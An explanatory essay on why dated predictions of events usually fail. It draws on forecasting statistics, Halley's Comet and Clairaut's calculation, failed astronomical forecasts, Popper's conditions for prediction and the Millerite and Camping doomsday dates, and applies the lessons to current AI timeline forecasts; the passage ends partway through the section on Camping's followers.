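# Why dated predictions of human events usually fail, and what that means for AI timelines

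## What it means to forecast a date

A date forecast is a claim that a named event will happen on a given day, in a given year or within a stated period. People have made such forecasts about the end of the world, recessions, revolutions and new machines, and most of the dates passed without the event. Astronomers do far better, since they can date an eclipse centuries ahead and predicted a date for the 1759 return of Halley's Comet before anyone saw it.

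In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that artificial intelligence (AI) good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Half a year earlier, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for a broader milestone. Comparing such forecasts requires a few ideas from statistics and weather forecasting.

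### Whether, roughly when, and on what date

In June 2011, a few months into the uprising against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, the Israeli defence minister Ehud Barak told the Associated Press that Assad would probably fall in three to six months. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Wishful thinking or faulty intelligence?*, Barak said on 6 December that he did not know whether it would take weeks or months, but five days later he said weeks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Assad has weeks left*, he also told the Washington Post that the fall was basically inevitable and "not a matter of months or years". Assad did fall, as Barak predicted, but on the night of 7 December 2024, about thirteen years later than he had forecast.

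A forecaster can claim that an event will happen, that it will happen in some rough period, or that it will happen on a particular date within that period. If the date is right, the other two claims are right as well. So the date can't be more likely than either of them, and it is usually much less likely. Predicting a date also requires different evidence from predicting the event. Mass defections from the Syrian army were a reason to think Assad would fall, but they gave little idea of whether that would take one year or ten.

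People find it hard to account for the time span of a forecast. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one group of forecasters how likely Assad was to fall within three months, and another group how likely he was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% and 41%. If the risk is steady, a 40% chance over three months means a 64% chance over six, because Assad has only a 36% chance of surviving both three-month periods (0.6 × 0.6). Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments, answered 15% for three months and 24% for six, and the second figure is close to the 28% that a steady risk implies. The Assad question was an extreme case. On Mellers's other questions, ordinary forecasters adjusted for the time span, but too little. In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock called awareness of this kind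 of error an important part of forecaster training.

A forecast can be more precise than "it will happen" without giving a date. Little (2009), in *Predictions*, listed the forms that a forecast about society can take, from "the system will be in state X at time T" to only the direction of change, with ranges and weighted scenarios in between. He thought that single events were particularly hard to forecast and that projecting stable trends into the near future was most defensible. The forecasts he was willing to make were somewhat loose, such as that unemployment in Michigan would pass 10% at some point in the next six months.

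Some human events, such as US presidential elections, have dates that are known in advance because people have agreed on them. Giving these dates requires no foresight, so it is not evidence that people can predict when unscheduled events will happen.

### A steady 5% chance

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens. The chance that it still has not happened after *n* years is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 8% after fifty years. A prediction that the event will happen within fifty years therefore has about a 92% chance of being right, but a prediction that it will happen in a particular year has at most a 5% chance. That maximum is for the first year. The chance for the tenth year is only about 3%, because the event must first fail to happen nine times (0.95⁹ × 0.05).

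| Claim | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| It will happen within 100 years | 99% |
| It will happen within 50 years | 92% |
| It will happen within 10 years | 40% |
| It will happen next year | 5% |
| It will happen in the tenth year from now | 3% |
| It will happen on one named day next year | about 1 in 7,000 |

The median wait is about 13.5 years, meaning the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. There is a 10% chance that it comes within about 2 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 45. These figures hold only if the forecaster knows the yearly chance exactly. It could be 2% instead, which would make the median wait 34 years.

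The most likely single year in this example is always the next one, although the event will probably not happen then. A forecaster's most likely year can therefore be much earlier than their median. This difference has caused confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known AI scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

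The median date also moves later as time passes without the event. After ten years, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date is ten years later, even though nobody made a mistake. A date that keeps moving later can be a sign of bad forecasting, but doesn't prove it.

Earthquake scientists use this model. The US Geological Survey (USGS) derives most earthquake probabilities from the average rate of past earthquakes, assuming that the yearly rate is constant. It distinguishes these probabilities from predictions, which must give a date and time, a location and a magnitude. According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and its own scientists do not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

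If the chance of an event is climbing fast rather than holding steady, most of the probability may fall within a few years, and a forecaster can reasonably put 30% or more on one of them. But to do that, the forecaster needs evidence about the pace of change as well as evidence that the event is coming.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who is unsure can give a probability. A single outcome then rarely shows whether the forecast was good, because an event with a 70% chance should not happen about three times in ten. Over many forecasts, readers can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time.

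The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

On 5 and 6 December 2024, for example, 29 people answered the question *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Together they gave a 70% chance that he would be. He lost power within two days, so they scored (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 95% would have scored 0.90.

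That same week, a user of another site, Good Judgment Open, asked *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (rjfmgy, 2024), which let people spread their probability over four periods. The 64 who took part ended with 80% on the period before 2 April 2025, 12% on 2 December 2025 or later, and the rest in between. As a yes-or-no forecast about the first period, that scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The average of the two sites' scores is 0.265, slightly worse than saying 50% both times. The scores don't show which site is better, because the crowds were different and may have seen different news. But Good Judgment Open's forecasters had the easier target, because their first period lasted four months and the other site's window lasted less than four weeks.

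Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. Squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Either exaggerating or hedging therefore worsens the expected score.

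Brier's example used ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, which is half of his, the forecaster scored about 0.10. Someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21. Someone who said "no rain" every time would have been right on seven of the ten occasions but scored worse, at 0.30. The person who always said 30% was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also has to give higher probabilities when the event happens than when it doesn't.

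*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters on one leaderboard as of October 2025. Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because anyone can score well on easy questions.

### Base rates and reference classes

The 30% in Brier's example is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened. Forecasts of a given kind also have a base rate, which is how often they have come true. Brier advised a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another to state the long-run frequency. Likewise, a sensible first step in judging a dated forecast is to look at how earlier ones like it turned out, before weighing its details.

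A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to, and every case belongs to many such sets. To estimate the chance that a certain aircraft will crash, an analyst could count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of that make, or among those the same airline has flown in the past ten years. The estimates will differ, and the analyst cannot calculate which one to use. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but usually contains fewer examples, so its base rate is less reliable. Much of the disagreement over AI forecasts is about which reference class to use.

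### What lists of famous failures leave out

Collections of bad predictions are poor evidence about forecasting, because the collector chose each item for being wrong. In the earlier example, an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each year. If twenty people each name a different one of the next twenty years, at least nineteen of them will be wrong, however well they understand the odds. There is also a 64% chance that one of them will be right and appear to have foreseen the event. We would learn nothing about their skill from either the wrong predictions or the right one.

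Famous successes mislead in the same way. USGS describes a forecast in China several decades ago that relied on small tremors and odd animal behaviour. Many people slept outdoors because of it and survived the earthquake. But such signs are rarely followed by a large earthquake, and most earthquakes come without any. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors, and thousands of people died.

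Some selection happens before anyone compiles a list of predictions. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), people are more likely to make and record predictions of AI if they name near dates, and optimists about AI are more likely to become experts in it. Both tendencies would make the recorded dates too early on average, though the size of the effect is largely guesswork.

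A fair record of forecasts includes every forecast of a given kind, even the dull ones and the ones that came true. The forecasters must also have fixed their terms beforehand. Otherwise they can count a near miss as a hit, as self-declared earthquake predictors do when they claim credit for a quake that only remotely fits their prediction.

### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. He added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would qualify:

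- AI that could, unaided, do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

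A system could meet this definition without matching humans at everything, but it would still have to change society enormously. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most newcomers misunderstood the term, perhaps because of talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which typically refers to a much smaller change.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it works best as a set of probabilities for different years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, separately, when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with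 a median date of 2047.

People who quote "2050" tend to drop the assumption. Putting it back gives the experts roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians across many people do not multiply exactly.)

Forecasters also differ over what they are dating. AI Impacts found one researcher who took human-level AI to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, and another who took it to mean a machine that can do around 80% of human jobs. Forecasters can also mean different things by "predict". Some give the year by which AI is more likely than not to have arrived, and others give the year by which its arrival is almost certain. If "almost certain" means 90%, two people who both think AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year could give dates about 14 and 45 years away.

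The milestones in current forecasts are more exact, but they are not the same milestone:

- **AGI**, for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page has a different wording, with "top human performance" as the bar and no limit on cost.
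- **Automated Coder**, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it was then mid-2028.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher** is the milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.
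- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The same group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

An Automated Coder could exist years before AGI, so a forecaster could consistently give 2028 for the first and 2050 for the second. The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates. This kind of AI doesn't have to meet the panel's conditions on cost and commercial release, but it requires more skill than the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still expect it about two decades sooner. They had about six more months of evidence than the panel, but most of the gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

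## The return of Halley's Comet in 1759

In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in 1758. *Halley's Quest* (Wakefield, 2005) called it the first forecast of its kind. Halley died in 1742, and in 1758 three French astronomers calculated the date more precisely and were right to within about a month.

### How Halley recognised the comet

A comet bright enough to see without a telescope appears every year or so, according to History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet*, and Halley's Comet takes anywhere from 74 to 79 years to orbit the Sun. Nobody could have identified it by looking for a regular gap in a list of dates. Halley used Isaac Newton's theory of gravity to distinguish it from other comets.

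In Newton's theory, a comet follows a curve round the Sun. A few numbers describe that curve, including its tilt, its direction and the distance of its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun. Halley worked out these numbers for 24 comets seen between 1337 and 1698. Rigaud explained in *Some account of Halley's Astronomiae Cometicae Synopsis* that finding each position on the curve required solving a cubic equation, so Halley drew up a table of solutions he could reuse.

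The comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had almost the same orbits, and Halley concluded that they were one comet. But it bothered him that, by his dates, the comet took 76 years and 52 days to return in 1607 and only 74 years and 323 days to return in 1682. He suspected that the planets' gravity had changed the timing, since astronomers already knew that Jupiter's pull changed the length of Saturn's year.

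Rigaud traced how Halley's confidence changed between editions. In the Latin text of 1705, Halley predicted the return "confidently". By 1715 he had softened this to "I think I may venture to foretell". He grew bolder again after finding reports of comets in 1305, 1380 and 1456, at similar intervals. He also noticed that the comet had spent months near Jupiter in 1681, and reasoned that Jupiter's pull had, on balance, sped it up. A faster comet travels farther from the Sun and takes longer to return, so he moved the date to the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. He had not calculated the size of the delay, and he called this part of his work "nothing but a light trial".

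He was also lucky. Until the nineteenth century this was the only comet that astronomers knew to return, and it happened to be on his list. Halley had three candidates, and people remember the one that succeeded. He gave the comet of 1680 a period of 575 years, but according to History Today it will not be back for another 9,000 years. He also suspected that the comets of 1532 and 1661 were the same one, which would have brought it back around 1790. He later dropped the idea, but other astronomers published tables showing where to look, and no comet came.

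### Adding 618 days

The mathematician Alexis Clairaut had already worked on the Moon's orbit, which depends on the pull of both the Earth and the Sun. He recruited the astronomer Jérôme Lalande and the mathematician Nicole-Reine Lepaute to help with the comet. No simple formula gives the position of a comet pulled by both the Sun and a planet, so they had to calculate it step by step around the orbit. Pecker's *Clairaut astronome* (2015) describes Lalande and Lepaute finding the comet's distances from Jupiter and Saturn, which they needed to calculate how strongly each planet pulled on it. According to *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude* (2007), in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers, the work took the three of them six full months.

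They calculated how much longer the comet's current orbit would take than its previous one. The comet had last passed perihelion on 14 September 1682 in the modern calendar. If the two orbits had taken the same time, it would have returned on about 4 August 1757. Jupiter's pull added 518 days, which moved the date to early January 1759, and Saturn's pull added another 100, which moved it to the middle of April.

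Clairaut announced the result to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 14 November 1758. The astronomer Charles Messier, who was searching for the comet at the time, reported the forecast only as "towards the middle of April" in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet*. The comet passed perihelion on 13 March 1759. Later writers made the forecast more exact than it was. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, gave 13 April, and the Biographical Encyclopedia gives 15 April.

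Other people had tried to explain the uneven intervals without calculating the pull of the planets. According to Wakefield, some suggested that there were two comets, each returning every 151 years, and others that the period was shrinking by a fixed amount each time. Halley's dates make it possible to work out what each rule would have predicted:

| Rule | Perihelion expected | Error |
|---|---|---|
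| The interval shrinks again by the same amount | May 1756 | 2 years 10 months early |
| The last interval repeats | August 1757 | 19 months early |
| The average of the two intervals | March 1758 | 12 months early |
| Two comets, each every 151 years | November 1758 | 4 months early |
| Clairaut's calculation | mid-April 1759 | 1 month late |

The two-comet rule came fairly close only because the long interval happened to be nearer the truth, and nobody had a reason to choose it over the other rules in advance. Clairaut did have a reason for his date. He predicted that the comet's orbit would take 618 days longer than the previous one. It took 586 days longer, so his estimate of the delay was off by about 5%.

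### Why Clairaut could state his error in advance

Clairaut warned that the small quantities he had neglected might "very possibly make a month's difference". He chose a month because he knew which terms he had left out of his equations and roughly how much they could matter. He had also tested the method against the known lengths of the comet's earlier orbits and found errors of about that size. Whewell added that Clairaut had rushed the work to publish before the comet appeared.

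A margin like this covers only the errors a forecaster knows about. Clairaut could not allow for the pull of Uranus or Neptune, because nobody had discovered either planet. The comet reached perihelion 32 days before 14 April, at about the limit of his one-month margin.

Clairaut announced his date four months before the comet returned, while Halley had published his 53 years before. Halley's revised forecast was right whether the return is dated by the first sighting or by perihelion, but his original "1758" was right only by the first sighting. A German amateur saw the comet through a telescope on Christmas Day 1758, and it reached perihelion ten weeks into 1759.

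Later astronomers improved on Clairaut's method. The best prediction of the comet's next return, in 1835, was about four days too early, and the best prediction for 1910 was about three days too early. Better arithmetic could not remove the remaining error, because gravity isn't the only force on a comet. Sunlight heats its ice, and the escaping gas pushes it slightly off course.

### How precisely astronomers can date an eclipse

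Eclipses are easier to date than comets. The Moon and the Earth can always be observed, and their positions repeat in cycles. One of these, the saros, lasts 18 years and about 11 days, after which the Sun, Moon and Earth return to nearly the same arrangement. Ancient observers found such cycles in their records long before anyone had a theory of gravity. The emperor Claudius feared unrest over an eclipse due on his birthday in AD 45, so he announced its time and extent beforehand.

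Astronomers today calculate the orbits directly, and can predict the time of an eclipse in the next few years to within about a second. The next total solar eclipse, on 2 August 2027, will reach its maximum near Luxor in Egypt shortly after 10:06 universal time.

Astronomers can reliably predict the date of an eclipse around the year 3000, but the clock time is uncertain by about half an hour. Most of this uncertainty comes from the Earth's rotation. The tides slow it down, and movements inside the planet make it slightly irregular, so nobody knows exactly which side of the Earth will be facing the Sun when the Moon's shadow arrives.

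### How small errors grow over millions of years

Over much longer periods, even the planets become unpredictable. Each planet pulls on all the others, so a small error in one planet's position causes small errors in the calculated pull on the rest, which cause further errors in position. In a chaotic system like this, errors multiply by a fixed factor in each period of time.

The French astronomer Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that the inner solar system is chaotic. For the Earth, errors grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years:

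error after *t* million years ≈ starting error × 10^(*t*/10)

Suppose astronomers knew the Earth's position today to within 15 metres. Their forecast of its position 10 million years from now would be off by only 150 metres. Their forecast for 100 million years from now would be off by 150 million kilometres, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so they could not predict where in its orbit the Earth would be.

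Even if astronomers measured the starting position a thousand times more precisely, they could predict only 30 million years further ahead. So they can forecast next century's eclipses very accurately but cannot forecast eclipses 100 million years from now, although the same law of gravity applies to both.

Astronomers can still give probabilities over these periods. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran about 2,500 simulations of the next five billion years, with starting orbits for Mercury that differed by less than a metre. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so stretched that the planet could collide with Venus or fall into the Sun. The simulations give a probability for such an event but no useful date.

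Halley's Comet becomes unpredictable much sooner than the planets do, because it crosses their paths and sometimes passes close to one. Estimates of how long errors in its predicted path take to multiply range from decades to a few centuries. Clairaut was forecasting a single orbit, so the errors had little time to build up.

### The star merger predicted for 2022

Astronomers have also predicted the dates of events for which they had no law as reliable as gravity is for orbits. KIC 9832227 is a pair of touching stars that orbit each other every 11 hours. In *Prediction of a red nova outburst in KIC 9832227*, Molnar, Van Noord and colleagues (2017) forecast that the two would merge in 2022.2, give or take 0.7 years, in an explosion visible without a telescope.

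Molnar and colleagues based the forecast on one earlier case, V1309 Scorpii, another pair of touching stars, which had merged and exploded in 2008. Old observations showed that its orbital period had been shrinking faster and faster before the merger. They fitted a curve of the same shape to the period of KIC 9832227. The merger date was one of the numbers in the fitted equation, so the precision of "0.7 years" depended on the curve being the right one.

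In *KIC 9832227* (2018), Socia and colleagues rejected the forecast. A NASA planet search called Vulcan had observed the pair in 2003, and the time at which one star passed in front of the other did not fit the curve. The team then rechecked the older data and found that a time from 1999, which had helped shape the curve, was wrong by nearly an hour. The merger forecast for 2022 did not happen.

The observed period did change, but nobody knows why. The most likely explanation is that a third star pulls the pair towards and away from the Earth, which changes how long their light takes to arrive and makes the period appear to change. Salinas and Howell (2023) looked for such a star with the 8.1-metre Gemini North telescope in *A speckle search for the outer companion of KIC 9832227*. They found none at distances from the pair between 11 and 678 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

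Clairaut based his margin of a month on the errors he had found when testing his method on the comet's earlier orbits. Molnar and colleagues couldn't test their method this way, because astronomers had watched only one pair of stars approach such a merger, and had recognised the pattern only afterwards.

### Waiting for T Coronae Borealis

T Coronae Borealis consists of a red giant and a white dwarf, the small, dense remains of a dead star. Gas from the giant collects on the white dwarf until the gas explodes, briefly making the star visible to the naked eye. It erupted in 1866 and 1946, and perhaps also in 1217 and 1787. An interval of about 80 years suggested that the next eruption would come in the mid-2020s.

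In 2023 the star began to fade, as it had before its 1946 eruption, and this seemed to be a more specific warning. The astronomer Bradley Schaefer predicted an eruption in 2025.5, give or take 1.3 years. EarthSky's *When will the Blaze Star erupt?* (2026) reported that scientists had expected the eruption as early as 2024. But the star brightened again that year without exploding.

Later predictions included 25 June 2026, from a method that assumes eruptions come a whole number of orbits apart. Two days before that date, Wood (2026), in *A 'new' star could finally appear in the night sky this week*, told readers to watch for the explosion. Schaefer's predicted range ended in October, and in mid-November the star had still not erupted, according to *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?*. In that article, Schaefer said everyone was very confident that it would erupt soon, and Elizabeth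 Hays, an astrophysicist at NASA, said she would be a little surprised if it took until 2030.

Schaefer explained why astronomers can be sure of the eruption but not of its date. The star explodes when enough gas has piled up, and astronomers cannot accurately measure how much gas that is or how fast it is arriving. The remaining wait is the mass still needed divided by the rate of arrival, so an error in either quantity changes the predicted date.

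In *When will T Coronae Borealis next erupt as a nova?*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how much the eruption date depends on how fast gas falls onto the star. The star was dimmer in the decade before 2023 than in the years before 1946, which suggests that less gas had fallen, and from this they roughly estimated the missing mass. If gas keeps arriving at the fast rate of that decade, the star will need about 5 more years to gain that mass, compared with 9.5 at a rate halfway between fast and slow and 138 at the slow rate.

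Pei and colleagues also tried using past intervals alone, but they had only three: 81.44, 78.39 and 79.75 years. The first is an average over seven supposed cycles between 1217 and 1787, and astronomers are unsure of both dates. They assumed the intervals followed a bell curve and calculated a 30.2% chance that the star, which had not erupted by 11 July 2026, would do so before the end of the year. When they left out one interval at a time, the probability ranged from 20% to 64%. They concluded that the data did not support a single date.

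Others have given one anyway. *The Recurrent Nova TCrB* (2026) puts the eruption on 26 February 2027, with a margin of about a month. That is as narrow as Clairaut's margin, but the method is much less well supported. Although the eruptions are unpredictable, astronomers know that the two stars orbit each other about every 227.6 days and can predict their positions years ahead.

### Popper's three conditions

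The philosopher Karl Popper thought the success of astronomy had misled people about history. If scientists can predict the date of an eclipse, it seems natural to hope that a science of society could predict the date of a revolution. Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that would allow such predictions, and Karl Marx was his main example of a historicist.

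The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out Popper's distinction between conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. To turn one into a prophecy, a scientist must also know that X holds and, for a distant date, that it will keep holding. Clairaut's prediction was that the comet would arrive in mid-April if only the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn pulled on it and they all started from the positions he used. He could drop the "if" because these conditions were very nearly true and nothing was going to change them before April.

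According to Popper, long-term prophecies of this kind are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent":

- **Isolated** means that nothing outside the system affects it much. The nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light years away, so astronomers can ignore its pull when they date an eclipse. A country has trade, migration, wars and epidemics, any of which can reach it from outside.
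- **Stationary** doesn't mean motionless. It means that the system keeps working in the same way. The Sun and planets have almost the same masses as they did in 1759, and gravity has not changed. In a society the institutions and technology change, so a rule that fitted the last century may not fit this one.
- **Recurrent** means that the same motions happen again and again, so that people can measure them and check their forecasts. Astronomers have records of thousands of eclipses. No revolution repeats an earlier one in the way that one eclipse repeats another.

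The failed star forecasts fit this account well. T Coronae Borealis erupts repeatedly but isn't stationary, because the flow of gas speeds up and slows down. The merger of KIC 9832227 would have been neither stationary nor recurrent, since two stars can merge only once. Popper also warned against confusing laws with trends. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend alone cannot support an unconditional forecast. The shrinking period of KIC 9832227 was such a trend.

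Even when a system meets Popper's three conditions, chaos can prevent accurate prediction. The solar system will remain fairly isolated, stationary and recurrent for the next 100 million years, but nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit by then. A forecaster also needs errors to grow slowly compared with the lead time.

The number of objects in a system also doesn't determine whether it is predictable. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) gives the example of a planetary system still forming, in which so many pieces of debris pull on one another that nobody could predict its course. Our solar system has many objects too, but the Sun has more than 99% of the mass and the planets keep well apart. Their pulls on one another are therefore small corrections that Clairaut could add one at a time.

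Popper also doubted forecasts of history partly because nobody can know today what people will discover later, and because people, unlike comets, may react to a forecast. His critics think he overstated his case. The philosopher Hudelson argued that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist, and that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper claimed.

Hudelson has a point about what Popper proved. A society can be unlike the solar system and still be predictable in some ways. Statisticians can estimate quite well how many 70-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because those people are already 50 and death rates usually change slowly. But the estimate depends on having good data about a fairly stable part of society. Someone who names the year of a revolution would need similar grounds for the date, and a successful eclipse forecast doesn't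 provide them.

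## The end of the world on 22 October 1844, and later religious dates

In the early 1840s, tens of thousands of Americans expected Jesus Christ to return and the world to end. William Miller, a farmer from New York State, had calculated the year from the Bible. One of his followers, Samuel Snow, later calculated the day as 22 October 1844.

### Miller's calculation

Miller started from a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto 2,300 days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." According to Christianity Today, he converted in 1816, studied the Bible for two years and concluded that the world had about 25 years left. He reasoned in four steps:

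1. The cleansing of the sanctuary means the purging of the earth by fire.
2. A "day" in prophecy means a year, so the verse refers to 2,300 years.
3. The 2,300 years began in 457 BC, a date Miller took from Archbishop James Ussher's chronology of the Bible.
4. 2,300 minus 457 is 1843, so the end will come in 1843.

Only the fourth step is arithmetic, and its result is off by one year. There is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so only 457 years separate a day in 457 BC from the same day in AD 1. The remaining 1,843 of the 2,300 years end in AD 1844.

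The first three steps were choices. Someone who took the 2,300 days literally would have got a little over six years. Moving the starting year by ten years would also have moved the predicted end of the world by ten years. Miller had no past cases to test his method on, as Clairaut did with the earlier orbits of Halley's Comet.

Miller was cautious about the date at first, and the title of his 1838 book put the Second Coming "about the year 1843". As the year approached, people demanded something more definite. In January 1843 he announced that the end would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844, which he took to be the Jewish year. He asked his followers to keep their faith if he turned out to be slightly wrong. Accounts of his dates differ. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, by the religious scholar Melton (1985), gave Miller's first date as October 1843.

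### How Snow chose 22 October

Samuel Snow was a lapsed Christian who regained his faith after reading a second-hand copy of Miller's lectures. *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, an Adventist history from EGW Writings, describes how he reached his date.

Snow used another prophecy in Daniel, about a period of seventy weeks. If a day means a year, seventy weeks are 490 years, and the Millerites believed these were the first 490 of the 2,300. Snow placed the crucifixion in the middle of the last of these seven-year "weeks". The crucifixion took place in spring, so the week ended three and a half years later, in the autumn of AD 34. The remaining 1,810 years ended in the autumn of 1844.

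This puts the crucifixion in AD 31, but nobody knows the year for certain. The radio preacher Harold Camping later used AD 33. Snow's method would have given 1846 if he had used that year.

Snow used the festivals of Jewish law to find the day. He believed that Christ's first coming had fulfilled the spring festivals exactly, and that the Second Coming would do the same for the autumn ones. He chose the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh Jewish month, which the Millerites matched to 22 October.

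| Step | Result | Arithmetic or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The cleansed sanctuary is the earth | The verse is about the end of the world | Choice |
| A day means a year | 2,300 years | Choice |
| The count begins in 457 BC | A starting point | Choice |
| Add 2,300 years, with no year zero | 1844 | Arithmetic |
| The crucifixion falls in the middle of the seventieth week | Autumn | Choice, then arithmetic |
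| The Second Coming fulfils the Day of Atonement | Tenth day of the seventh month | Choice |
| Convert to the modern calendar | 22 October | Arithmetic, after choosing a version of the Jewish calendar |

Each step made the date more precise but added an assumption. If even one assumption was wrong, there was no reason to expect anything on 22 October.

Snow began to argue for the autumn in public in February 1844, but few people were interested. Miller's year then ran out, and a month later he admitted his error. In August Snow gave three talks at a camp meeting in Exeter, New Hampshire, and his date spread quickly. Supporters handed out hundreds of thousands of copies of his four-page paper, the *True Midnight Cry*. Other Millerite leaders held back at first but joined one by one, and eventually Miller did too. Snow's argument had changed little since February. The main difference was that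 the Millerites no longer had another date to look forward to.

### What became of the Millerites

Christianity Today put the number of believers at more than 50,000, while American Heritage estimated that Miller had hundreds of thousands of followers. When nothing happened on 22 October, most of them lost faith in the prophecy, and many turned against Miller, who died in 1849. The day became known as the Great Disappointment.

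Some of those who remained chose new dates, such as 1854. Melton found that fewer people accepted a new date after each failure. Another group of leaders adopted 1874, then 1878, then 1881, and later formed the Jehovah's Witnesses. Conway Hall, a London humanist venue, listed the Witnesses' later dates as 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. According to *How Prophecy Succeeds*, the Witnesses changed their dates mostly because they reinterpreted biblical chronology, and less because predictions had failed. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a failed date is a good reason to recheck the chronology.

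Hiram Edson, a Millerite in Port Gibson, New York, came to believe that a different event had happened on the predicted date. He and his neighbours had waited in his barn until midnight. The next day, on his way to comfort other believers, he concluded that the sanctuary in Daniel was in heaven. He decided that Christ had entered its inner room for the first time on 22 October and begun work that he had to finish before coming to earth. Nobody could check this, but the Millerites who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had about 16 million members by 2012. They still believe that Christ will return soon, but they refuse to set a date, citing a verse in Matthew that no man can know it.

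Planning around a predicted date can also harm a movement. The Catholic Apostolic Church, founded in Britain in the early 1830s, expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855. It had no arrangements for appointing clergy after that, and according to Conway Hall, this is why it died out.

### Harold Camping and 21 May 2011

Harold Camping was the president of Family Radio, one of the largest Christian radio networks in the United States. His 1992 book *1994?* suggested, without claiming certainty, that the end might begin on 6 September 1994. He was certain about his next date, 21 May 2011. He said that God would take the saved up to heaven that day, in the rapture, and that everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world on 21 October.

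In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) explained how Camping got the year. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God warns that rain will come in seven days, and a New Testament letter compares a day to a thousand years, so Camping concluded that the world would end 7,000 years after the flood. Subtracting 4,990 from 7,000 gives 2010, and he added a year because there was no year zero, which gives 2011. Camping avoided the mistake in Miller's subtraction, but his prediction also failed.

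He chose the day by counting 722,500 days from the crucifixion, which he placed on 1 April AD 33. The total is correct only if the modern calendar is extended back to AD 33 and both the first and last days are counted. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars promoting the date, through advertising that included 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

### Five dollars now or $500 later

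People might profess a belief like this to fit in with their friends, so Augenblick and colleagues, who are economists, used money to test whether Camping's followers really believed it. Anyone who was sure that the rapture would come on 21 May should have preferred $5 before that day to any amount after it.

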